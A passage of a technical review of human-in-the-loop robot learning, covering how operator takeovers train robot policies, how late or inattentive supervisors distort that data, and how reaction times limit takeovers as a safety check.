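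The runs with takeovers seem to contain most of what the policy needs. In the nut task, the researchers cut more than 3,000 runs to 500, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first. The policy trained on these 500 runs did at least as well as the one trained on all the data, and it reached a 90% success rate in half the training time. Discarding the runs with the most takeovers first did not work as well.

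The share of steps under human control fell from round to round, faster than with IWR. Takeovers also became rarer and shorter in the nut task. But a single operator per task supplied all the data and still had to watch the robot constantly, so the drop in human control didn't reduce supervision time.

Liu and colleagues also report that the person and robot together completed the task 100% of the time. This is the closest these studies come to a safety result, but it is a weak one. In their example of a takeover, the operator steps in after a gear has got stuck and frees it, the robot finishes, and the run counts as a success. The 100% figure shows that people could repair the robot's errors in tasks that allow repairs, but it doesn't measure what share of harmful errors they would have stopped in time.

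### Takeovers inside reinforcement learning

A policy that copies people will also copy their hesitations and detours. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which people still take over, but the robot learns from a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. An image classifier, trained beforehand on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, decides whether the task is complete. Collecting these examples takes around five minutes.

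The core of the system is a learned function Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward the robot can still expect if it takes action a in state s. Training pushes it towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 and one 100 steps away only 0.37. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q, so it has a reason to be quick, and it can depart from the person's movements when it finds something better.

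Takeovers help mainly with exploration. A robot that acts at random will almost never push a memory module into its slot, and without a single success it has no reward to learn from. The software keeps two stores of data, one that starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience. It saves human steps from takeovers in both stores but the robot's steps only in the second. Each training batch draws equally from the two, so human steps have extra influence, as in IWR, but the reward determines whether the policy keeps using those actions.

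Luo and colleagues tried this on 12 tasks, and the policy succeeded in all 100 test runs of each task. On ten of them, they compared it with HG-DAgger, using the same number of training episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Some of the results are below.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Inserting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
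| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Mounting a car dashboard part | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Averaged over the ten tasks, HG-DAgger succeeded in 54% of runs and needed 10.2 seconds per run, while HIL-SERL needed 5.6 seconds. This is a large difference, and it is hard to see how chance could explain it. (A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.)

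To find out how much the takeovers contributed, Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% at inserting the memory module and to zero at mounting the dashboard part, but stayed at 100% at flipping an object in a pan.

In another task, the robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues supplied 30 demonstrations instead of using takeovers, because real-time correction was impractical. The policy still reached a 100% success rate. The warning in the footnote on HG-DAgger applies to this kind of case. The robot could learn the movement without takeovers, but a person watching would have had little chance of stopping a bad stroke.

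HIL-SERL's instructions to the operator also conflict with the aim of preventing every error. HIL-SERL tells operators to correct specific mistakes and otherwise let the robot explore. It advises against repeatedly using long takeovers to complete the task, since this makes the Q function overestimate values and can destabilise training. An operator who follows this advice will sometimes deliberately let the robot fail. This is acceptable because the main protection is a low-level controller, rather than the operator's reactions. The controller limits how hard the arm can press on things, so the robot can try random actions without breaking the parts.

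During training, the share of time under human control dropped to zero for HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently for HG-DAgger. Researchers still compare new methods with both systems. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026), for instance, does so on five real tasks. Its method starts with 20 demonstrations and adds live corrections made with a desktop controller.

### Corrections for large pretrained policies

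HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch for each task. Robot companies now develop much larger policies that are first trained on thousands of hours of data from many robots and that follow written instructions. One of these companies, Physical Intelligence, combines takeovers with the robot's own practice in *π*0.6*.

Its method, RECAP, trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose the network predicts 500 steps now and, 50 steps later, predicts 420. The robot got 80 steps closer in 50 steps, and the researchers call the difference of 30 the advantage. RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as part of its input. In use, the software sets the label to "positive".

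Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the second network predicts. *π*0.6* calls this reasonable on the assumption that experts always give good corrections, but elsewhere says that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

For espresso, people corrected the robot in 429 episodes, and it worked alone in another 414. For varied laundry, there were 287 corrected episodes and 450 autonomous ones. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 360 corrected and 600 autonomous episodes. The final policy succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at every task except varied laundry. It also more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items completed per hour.

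The researchers used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because the policy had become about as fast as the expert, which made it hard to correct. It still completed 50% more items per hour after two rounds of practice. This speed would also make takeovers less reliable as a safety check, because a person who can barely keep up with a robot folding shirts will struggle to catch its errors.

*π*0.6* does not report espresso or box policies trained without takeovers, so it is difficult to say how much the takeovers contributed to the other results. In one experiment, the policy learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts. The main text attributes this result to practice alone, without takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment.

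### Training during the shift

RECAP collects data first and then trains a new policy. TIDE, the system in *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), updates the policy on eight graphics processors while a two-armed robot keeps working. The system releases an updated policy after every five successful episodes, and the robot switches to it before starting another episode. One session takes less than an hour from the first run to the final policy.

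TIDE labels each action chunk by who carried it out, human or policy, and gives the policy this label as an input. It uses no reward function and no network that scores actions. When the robot is deployed, the software sets the label to "human". The robot can therefore learn from its own movements without treating them as equal to the person's. Training also balances the two kinds of chunks, so that a small number of corrections isn't outweighed by the rest.

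A chunk covers 50 commands and gets a label only if the same side issued all of them. The software leaves out mixed chunks. At 30 commands a second, a takeover of less than 1.7 seconds can't fill a chunk, so it contributes no human example, even if it prevented damage.

In the task of inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the stored episodes contained 21.6 minutes of robot operation, and the person was in control for 3.69% of that time, or about 48 seconds. Gu and colleagues then tested the policy alone in 20 runs and counted the stages it completed. TIDE completed 80%, compared with 65% without the labels and 67.5% when it trained only on the human chunks from the session. The task has two stages, so each percentage is out of 40, and the differences of six and five stages are suggestive at best.

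The other three tasks were folding a towel, hanging one up and packing a chain into a box. On all four, TIDE did better than a policy trained on the same amount of extra demonstration. The gain from updating during the session was much smaller. A policy trained on takeovers of the same duration, but only after the session, completed as many runs as TIDE on the bit task, one fewer on each towel task and two fewer on the chain task, out of 20 per task. TIDE's main benefit is that the improved policy is available sooner.

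The figure of 3.69% comes only from episodes that the operator confirmed had ended in success. Gu and colleagues discarded runs that failed, timed out or ended in a stop, so the data leave out any run in which the operator reacted too late and the robot ruined the task. The data can therefore be used to estimate how little correction a successful run needed, but not how often correction came too late. The researchers describe the share of human control as a measure of the supervisor's workload, and they tested the policy's ability separately, without takeovers.

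### From one robot to a fleet

The largest recent systems pool the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. Some tasks took three to five minutes per run. The robots ran the current policy, people could take over when they chose, and a central computer updated the policy using data from all the robots. As in HIL-SERL, the policy received a reward of 1 only if a run succeeded. After a few hours of real operation, its average success rate was 95%.

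Wang and colleagues object that methods such as HG-DAgger use the robot's working time mainly to collect human actions to copy. Failed attempts, partial progress and unassisted successes all contain information that a copying method can't use well. The advantage of learning from outcomes was greatest in the long tasks, where small copying errors have the most time to build up.

With this approach, the person becomes less important for training. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on how performance changes with fleet size, in which fleets of up to 96 robots improved a shared policy with no additional human actions to learn from. If robots can generally learn this way, developers will have less reason to pay people to watch them just to collect data. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may lower costs, but withholding help that a robot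 needs can make it less safe. A developer who wants to remove the supervisor would therefore need to know which harmful errors that person has been stopping, which a higher success rate doesn't show.

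## What the timing of a takeover, or its absence, tells the robot

From each run, HG-DAgger learns only from what the supervisor does during a takeover. But the timing of the takeover is also informative, as is the period before it, when the supervisor left the robot alone. Several methods therefore treat the robot's actions as acceptable while nobody intervened, except for the last few before a takeover, which they treat as bad.

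This is right if the supervisor watches all the time and immediately steps in whenever an action isn't good enough. But attention lapses over long periods, and experiments from 2026 suggest that even in short sessions people react late and let many poor actions pass. Errors that the supervisor missed, or had not yet reacted to, then enter the training data as approved behaviour.

### Silence as approval

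Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) make this inference explicit in *Expert Intervention Learning*. They assume the expert considers some combinations of situation and action "good enough". While the robot stays among them, the expert leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves them, the expert takes over and steers it back.

Their method, EIL, gives each action a in a state s a score Q(s, a). Here a high score means a bad action (in HIL-SERL it was the other way round), and the robot always picks the action with the lowest score. Each recorded step puts a constraint on the score:

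- If the expert let the step pass, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- If the step came shortly before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- If the expert was in control, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

Spencer and colleagues set B, the score that separates acceptable actions from bad ones, to zero. Training can rarely satisfy every constraint, so it minimises the total amount by which the scores violate them. For example, an approved action with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total, while one with a score of −0.2 adds nothing.

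HG-DAgger in effect uses only the constraint for steps under the expert's control. Spencer and colleagues show with a toy example why this can fail. A robot can go left or right at a junction, and whenever it goes left, the expert eventually has to rescue it. The training data contain the rescue but nothing about the junction, so a robot that copies the rescue perfectly may still keep turning left. EIL also marks the left turn as bad, because a takeover followed it.

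They tried the method on a model car, a tenth of normal size, that had to get round a sharp right turn. At each step the car chose among 64 short preset paths. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, which is about three metres of driving, and the earlier ones as good. They picked 15 because the car's controller plans that many steps ahead, usually much longer than the expert takes to react. (Sirius leaves out the last 15 actions before a takeover, whereas EIL learns to avoid them.)

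In simulation, EIL learned from fewer samples than HG-DAgger, DAgger or behaviour cloning. On the real car, HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner, after 223 steps of expert control compared with 311 for EIL, but its final policy weaved down the corridor, with steering about 60% jerkier than EIL's. HG-DAgger's data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, while EIL could also learn from the smooth driving that the expert had not interrupted.

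That result came from an unusually reliable supervisor, though, whom Spencer and colleagues had trained to step in at about the same level of danger every time. When they replaced the person with a program that judged similar-looking views of a racing game very differently, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. In another simulation, they varied how readily the expert stepped in. An expert who intervened at every small flaw kept the car from reaching new situations, while one who hardly ever intervened gave it almost nothing to learn from. The best results came from experts between these extremes, so for training purposes a good supervisor has to let some mistakes happen.

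### Takeovers as a penalty

EIL needs someone to decide in advance how many steps before a takeover were bad. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) leaves this to reinforcement learning. It gives a reward of −1 for the action just before a takeover and zero for every other action, and the robot learns to incur as little penalty as possible. The usual discounting assigns some of the penalty to earlier actions, with less for those further back.

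The method also doesn't require the person to be good at the task. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to do the same, when it would be better to avoid getting that close. Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, so the timing of a takeover may be more reliable than the actions that follow.

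To test this, they built simulated supervisors whose skill and judgement could differ. One program supplied the movements during a takeover, and a separate value function judged the robot. The supervisor took over with a probability of 95% if its own action was better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and 5% otherwise. On a two-legged walking task, where 100 is the score of a good policy, they used a supervisor whose own walking scored about 20:

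| Method and timing of takeovers | Final score |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 12 |
| RLIF, random timing | 19 |
| RLIF, timing from poor judgement | 34 |
| RLIF, timing from good judgement | 103 |

In this test, the robot learned almost everything from the timing of the takeovers. Timing mattered much less when the supervisor walked well. RLIF then scored 107 even with takeovers at random times, presumably because the takeovers added many examples of good walking to the data.

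Luo and colleagues also prove a bound. Call the gap between a policy and the best possible one its shortfall. Then

shortfall of the learned policy ≤ min(shortfall in judgement, shortfall in skill) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the supervisor's. A clumsy supervisor with good judgement can therefore train a good policy. But the proof assumes that the takeovers really do follow the rule with the margin δ, and the simulated supervisors followed it by construction.

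Luo and colleagues also tried the method with a person, who used a 3D mouse to correct an arm fitting a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres to spare. After six rounds, or 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test runs. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of runs after seven rounds. A person's timing can therefore be informative enough to teach a robot, at least when one operator corrects a short task for a few minutes.

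A deeper problem is that avoiding takeovers isn't the same as doing the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how much depends on the supervisor's standards. If the supervisor steps in at every action that isn't the best one, only one policy avoids all takeovers, and it is the right one. If they step in at a single very bad action, a huge number of policies avoid takeovers, most of which are useless. In one of their simulations, a supervisor stopped a lunar lander only when it was descending too fast near the ground. The policy that learned with RLIF avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. (These were emergency stops rather than takeovers, but RLIF's penalty works the same way for both.)

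Their own method, RIFT, starts with a policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, and makes it costly to depart from it. The robot maximises the discounted sum of

−(1 if the supervisor steps in, otherwise 0) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL again measures how far the new policy π has moved from the old one, and ω sets the price. With this addition, the lander landed. The old policy has to contain something that the stops don't, however. When Pronovost and colleagues used a starting policy that had itself learned only from stops, its success rate stayed at about 50%. And when the stops depended only on the lander's horizontal state, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground, which no stop had warned against.

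That last result matters for safety because a robot that learns to avoid takeovers is not penalized for errors to which the supervisor never reacts. In principle, it could replace errors that people notice with errors that they miss, and the number of takeovers would still fall. None of these experiments tested for this with human supervisors.

### Supervisors who react late

Delay can ruin the inference even if the supervisor eventually reacts to every error. Pronovost and colleagues delayed the stops by a fixed number of steps, so RLIF's penalty fell on an action largely unrelated to the original mistake. RLIF's success rate on the lander was 62% without delay, 35% with a delay of 20 steps and 1% with 32 steps. (The intermediate results were uneven, with 27% at 8 steps and 44% at 12, and had wide margins of error.) RIFT stayed at about 99% even with a delay of 64 steps. This is encouraging,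 but the supervisor was simulated and its delay never varied.

Real delays do vary, because people tolerate small errors and react once these have added up. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* describes this with a hidden cost c(s, a) that the supervisor attaches to each of the robot's actions. The supervisor takes over when

sum of c(s, a) over the last w steps > α

With w at 30, a takeover at step 35 reflects everything since step 5. The threshold α is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted one, but a single terrible action can exceed it immediately in either case. Suppose a robot gradually leaves a path and the supervisor grabs the controls just before it hits a tree. The robot learns from the recording to swerve away from trees. Its actual mistake was leaving the path, but the recording may contain nothing about staying on it.

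The researchers measured the damage from late takeovers on a simulated humanoid trained with HG-DAgger. The three datasets below were the same size but differed in how late the expert took over.

| Delay of takeovers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4165 |
| Average | 3714 |
| High | 3343 |

Long delays before takeovers reduced the policy's reward by about a fifth and roughly tripled the rate at which runs ended early. HG-DAgger doesn't use the timing of takeovers, so the loss must come from the takeovers themselves, which began in worse situations and showed less about how to avoid them. The expert was a program because a humanoid with so many joints is too hard for a person to steer in real time.

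In the driving tasks, which people supervised, the researchers noticed unplanned delays. On several occasions the person did not react in time. Sometimes they saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent the crash. Waiting is reasonable when the policy often does recover, so supervisors may react more slowly as a robot improves.

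Nobody can report their own delay in milliseconds, but people can usually tell afterwards how late they were. The researchers therefore asked for a rating after each takeover, on a scale of four levels:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It had made a serious mistake that would have led to a crash within ten steps, had slowed down a lot, or had missed a clear opportunity.
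3. It was about to crash unless the person acted immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the person could no longer prevent the crash.

A four means the supervisor failed to catch the error. Comparing the number of fours with the number of twos and threes would give a rough estimate of how often supervisors caught errors in the simulator. That estimate would probably be too low for a supervisor who was trying to prevent every crash, since the researchers asked people to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved. They used the ratings to train the car, though, and their results are about how well it drove afterwards.

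LfDI (Learning from Delayed Intervention) uses the ratings to decide which stretches of driving can be compared. If the person took over at level 2, that stretch must have had a higher cost than one that passed without a takeover at level 1 or 2. It can't be compared with a stretch that passed at level 3, where larger errors might have gone uncorrected. The absence of a takeover is therefore weaker evidence of good driving when the supervisor is less attentive, a difference EIL cannot represent.

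From these comparisons, the software learns an estimate of c. If it gives two stretches total costs of C₁ and C₂, the probability that the first is the worse one is

e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)

so costs of 3 and 2 give 73%. Training adjusts the estimate to make the known comparisons as probable as possible. It also takes the expert's own actions, adds random noise to them, and requires the estimated cost to equal the size of the noise. This turned out to be essential, because comparisons alone do not pin down how costs should be distributed over the steps of a stretch. Finally, the policy learns to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

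On a simulated four-lane highway, 34% of LfDI's runs ended in failure, meaning a collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for EIL. EIL's cars also drove faster than those of the other methods compared with LfDI. The researchers attribute EIL's results to its treating much of the risky driving as approved because the supervisors had not yet reacted to it.

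The gap between 34% and 85% is partly due to extra data. LfDI also learned from runs without a supervisor, in which the software automatically rated every failure as a four. When it was trained without those runs, 50% of drives failed, still far fewer than 85%. The person's own ratings also mattered, since the failure rate was 58% when they were replaced with the delay level the researchers had asked for. The highway also gave the method the most to learn from, with more than 2,200 interventions. Its lead over HG-DAgger was smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, 24% of runs failed, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, 40% failed, compared with 45%, a difference about as large as the variation between results.

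Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) presented an earlier correction for slow reactions, one that doesn't use ratings, in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*. They interpolate the expert's takeovers back in time, so that the correction also covers moments before the person had reacted. They also split the policy in two. One part predicts a sub-goal, a situation the robot should reach a little later, and the other chooses actions that lead there. A sub-goal some way ahead depends less on exactly when the person took over. The method trained faster and produced better policies than ordinary learning from demonstrations. It seems best suited to a short lag between seeing and acting. A supervisor who deliberately waits, or who isn't looking, can be late by any amount, and LfDI's ratings are an attempt to deal with such delays.

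### What makes people step in

These methods still treat a takeover as a reaction to one or more bad actions. To find out when people actually step in, *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people as they each supervised a simulated robot arm learning three manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and steered the gripper with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs contain about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps.

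The researchers also trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used its value function V as a yardstick. V(s) is roughly γ^d, where d is the number of steps this policy needs to reach the goal from state s.

By this measure, the robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were almost as good as its other actions, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. The recent trend did differ, because V had usually levelled off or dropped over the preceding steps for all eight participants and all three tasks. People seem to tolerate a clumsy arm as long as it is making progress.

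The procedure may have contributed to this result. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had explained the job to them in those words, the instructions partly determined the finding.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the pattern into a model that makes a takeover more likely when

V(now) − V(nine steps ago) < −0.158

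They chose both numbers to fit the recordings. Because the threshold is negative, the arm has to lose progress to meet the condition, and standing still isn't enough. With γ at 0.99, the arm just meets it if it is 22 steps from the goal and then, nine steps later, 44 steps away, as might happen when it drops what it was carrying. The researchers' phrase for what makes people step in, "stalled progress", therefore somewhat understates what the fitted model detects.

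They compared this model with two others on recordings not used for fitting. One predicts a takeover when the robot's current action is poor, which is close to the rule behind RLIF's simulated supervisors. The other predicts takeovers at random, at the same rate as people intervened. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

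| Model of the supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress is the better predictor, but it is a weak one. More than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen, and it missed about two fifths of those that did. People usually let the robot continue even when this model predicted a takeover. A method that treats the absence of a takeover as approval would count the robot's behavior in all of those cases as good.

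People's actions after taking over were also far from ideal. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended further from its goal than it began. In 83.0%, it made less progress per step than the reference policy would have, which is less surprising because the reference policy is close to the best possible. Some of the backward movement may have been useful. An operator might back away to try again, as RaC operators are told to do, or grasp an object from the side that the reference policy never uses.

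Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the person's action with the action the robot would have taken in the same situation. The person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant, and the low end of that range is close to chance. So a takeover indicates roughly where the robot was in trouble, but the movement that follows may not correct the problem.

All eight participants were familiar with operating robots remotely, and the researchers had simplified the controls by fixing the gripper's orientation. Novices who also had to control the orientation would presumably have made worse corrections, but it is harder to guess when they would have taken over.

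The choice of simulated supervisor also affects which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks and ranked the methods by final success. Simulated supervisors that reacted to poor progress produced the same ranking. Those that reacted to single poor actions made HG-DAgger look too good, and those that intervened at random did the same for HIL-SERL. Four people and two tasks are a small sample, but a random ranking of six methods would match only once in 720 times. This casts some doubt on the simulated comparisons in the RLIF paper, where the supervisors responded to single actions. With the four real people, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available, though the peg and cloth tasks show that it can learn from a real person under other conditions.

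### Rewarding the correction

Human corrections are often poor but point in a useful direction, so Teegavarapu and colleagues use them as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus b to the robot's reward for each step of a takeover. This is almost the reverse of RLIF, which penalizes the step before a takeover and gives no special credit for the correction.

A bonus for takeovers sounds dangerous, because the robot might learn to get into trouble in order to collect it. With an ordinary value function this would happen. Take a bonus of 0.025, the value the researchers used in most experiments, and a takeover of 50 steps. With γ at 0.99, the discounted bonuses add up to

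0.025 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹) ≈ 0.99

which is nearly as much as the reward of 1 for completing the task. The value function would pass this amount back to the steps before the takeover, so the mistakes that led to it would look like excellent moves.

Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, known as critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward r:

Q_task(s, a) = r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

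The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

Q_opt(s, a) = r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

A step during a takeover therefore gets the 0.025 bonus at most once, and the steps before it get no bonus. The policy chooses actions that the optimistic critic rates highly and, to a small extent, copies the person's actions. The bonus needs no schedule for switching it off, because its influence fades as takeovers become rarer and make up a smaller share of the data.

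In simulation, Q-OIL with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, but with a single critic, performance fell as the bonus rose. When the simulated supervisor never failed at the task, copying it with HG-DAgger worked about as well as Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, so it is mainly useful if one expects people to correct the robot badly.

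On a real robot arm, one supervisor trained policies to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than the other methods', and the robot spent almost 30% less time under human control.

The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained policy for a two-armed robot, and compared it with the same method without the bonus. On a task that required putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in half of 30 trials and the comparison method in none. The supervisor was in control for 18.1% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the comparison method. On a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten trials and the comparison method in three, which is weak evidence by itself. The difference on the backpack task is too large to be luck in the test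 trials, but it could still reflect luck in training, because the reported numbers of takeovers (17 and 36) appear to come from a single training run for each method.

Neither critic penalises the actions before a takeover. The robot learns they were bad only because they delay or prevent the task reward. A harm that doesn't affect completion, such as scratching the table on the way to the bowl, would go unpunished even if it was why the person stepped in. RLIF would at least penalise the scratch. Combining its penalty with Q-OIL's bonus seems an obvious thing to try, though a late takeover would still penalise the wrong actions.

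### How much silence is worth

The absence of a takeover carries some information even when the supervisor is very unreliable. Pronovost and colleagues simulated a supervisor who ignored 99% of the steps at which they should have stopped the lander. RIFT still succeeded in 95% of test runs, while RLIF's success rate fell from 66% to 20%. Such a supervisor can still catch an error, because errors often last for many steps. If a fault persists for 100 steps, the supervisor has a 63% chance of reacting at some point. A reaction at the hundredth step may be good enough for training, but it may come far too late to prevent a crash.

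A simple calculation shows what silence is worth for a single stretch of operation. Suppose that 10% of stretches contain a harmful error and that the supervisor never steps in without reason. If no takeover occurs, the probability that the stretch contained an error anyway depends on how many errors the supervisor reacts to:

| Share of errors that lead to a takeover | Chance of an error in a silent stretch |
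|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

If an attentive supervisor doesn't take over, the chance that the robot has made an error falls from 10% to just over 1%. If the supervisor reacts to only a fifth of errors, it falls only to 8.2%, and a developer who treats the absence of a takeover as approval is training the robot mostly on unchecked behaviour.

To judge how strongly the absence of a takeover indicates good driving, the developer would need to know what share of errors lead to a takeover, which the takeover log doesn't show. Someone would have to search the stretches without takeovers for errors, or introduce errors on purpose and count the reactions. EIL avoided the problem by training its supervisor to be consistent, and LfDI by asking people how late they had been. But LfDI has ratings only where the person took over or the car visibly crashed, so an error that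 led to neither, such as a near miss the supervisor never noticed, would still count as good driving.

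## Reaction time against the time available

A takeover that comes too late can still provide training data, but it can't prevent the harm. To stop an error, a supervisor has to react within the time the error leaves them. In official records from California, safety drivers in test cars took control an average of 0.83 seconds after an alarm. That figure doesn't cover errors that raise no alarm, where the supervisor first has to notice that something is wrong. On robot arms, measured reaction times range from a quarter of a second, when people know exactly what to look for, to about two seconds in ordinary supervision, which is longer than some errors allow.

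### Adding up the delays

Suppose a robot arm is heading for a glass. The supervisor has to see that something is wrong, decide to step in, and press a button. If they work at a distance, the video and the command also spend time on the network. Then the arm has to slow down. The supervisor prevents the collision only if

noticing + deciding + moving + network delay + stopping < time available

The time available runs from the first visible sign of the error until harm can no longer be prevented. Here it ends when the gripper touches the glass, so the arm must have stopped by then. If the gripper turns towards the glass from 30 cm away and moves at 25 cm per second, the time available is 1.2 seconds. If the supervisor takes 0.4 seconds to notice, 0.2 to decide and 0.3 to press the button, and the arm takes 0.1 to stop, the total is 1 second, which leaves 0.2 seconds to spare. If the supervisor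 were looking elsewhere and took 0.7 seconds to notice, the total would be 1.3 seconds and the glass would break.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the human part of the response into the same three stages. Perceiving a movement typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, and longer if the movement is hard to see. For the hand they use Fitts's law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

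moving time = k · log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the stop button, S is the size of the button, and k is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With the hand 30 cm from a 4 cm button, the logarithm is 3 and the movement takes 0.21 to 0.36 seconds. A supervisor who already has a thumb on the button saves most of this time.

For the decision they propose signal detection theory, a model of how people tell a real signal from noise. The supervisor sees an ambiguous movement and should step in if it is at least β times as likely to come from an unsafe movement as from a safe one. The best value of β is

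β = (safe movements / unsafe movements) × (stakes in a safe movement / stakes in an unsafe one)

where the stakes are the value of the right decision plus the cost of the wrong one. Suppose that one movement in 100 is unsafe, and that the stakes are 100 times higher in an unsafe movement. β is then about 1, so the supervisor should step in as soon as the movement looks more like an unsafe one than a safe one. If the robot improves until only one movement in 1,000 is unsafe, β rises to about 10. A perfectly rational supervisor therefore demands stronger evidence as the robot gets better, and misses a larger share of the remaining errors. Helander and colleagues note that real people adjust less than the theory recommends. They also warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can make operators too reluctant to press the button.

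The machine's share of the delay depends on its speed, load and arm extension, and Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* gives separate figures for different values of each. A takeover can also take a moment to have any effect. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, the arm took a median of 0.15 seconds to follow the person's command.

### From reaction times to the catch rate

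The catch rate is the product of two shares:

catch rate = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors with enough time left

An error counts as noticed here only if the supervisor decides to act on it, so a supervisor who sees a car drifting and does nothing has missed the error. If a supervisor reacts to 80% of harmful errors and 75% of those reactions come in time, the catch rate is 60%.

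Helander and colleagues express the same relation as the probability of failure, which is the probability of a late response plus the probability of a wrong decision. In the example, the supervisor wrongly does nothing in 20% of cases, reacts too late in another 20%, and responds correctly and in time in the remaining 60%.

Estimating the second share requires the spread of reaction times and of the time available, not just their averages. Suppose a supervisor always takes one second to react and errors leave 1.5 seconds on average. If half of the errors leave 0.5 seconds and the other half leave 2.5, the supervisor is too late for half of them. Both times also need to come from the same situations, because people hurry when they can see that time is short.

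### Californian drivers after an alarm

The best-known reaction times come from reports that companies testing self-driving cars had to file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. Other companies gave upper bounds such as "< 1 sec", which were unusable for the analysis. The table covers takeovers after system failures, and its rows for road types combine the two companies.

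| Group | Takeovers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |
| Streets | 639 | 0.83 s | 0.83 s |
| Highways | 13 | 1.00 s | 0.50 s |

The two companies' mean reaction times are almost identical, although Mercedes-Benz recorded about one disengagement per mile and Google about one per 900 miles. This suggests that trained drivers respond to an alarm about equally fast whether alarms are common or rare, at least over that range.

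The spread of reaction times matters more for safety than the mean. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, which implies a long tail of slow reactions because no reaction can take less than zero seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, as is common for reaction times, about 4% of Google's takeovers and 8% of Mercedes-Benz's took more than two seconds.

The most common reaction time was about 0.8 seconds on highways and about 0.4 on streets. But there were only 13 highway cases, and the difference in means was not statistically significant. Reaction times also rose slightly as a company's cars covered more miles. The correlation was 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust in the cars. The software was also changing over those months,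 so trust is only one possible explanation.

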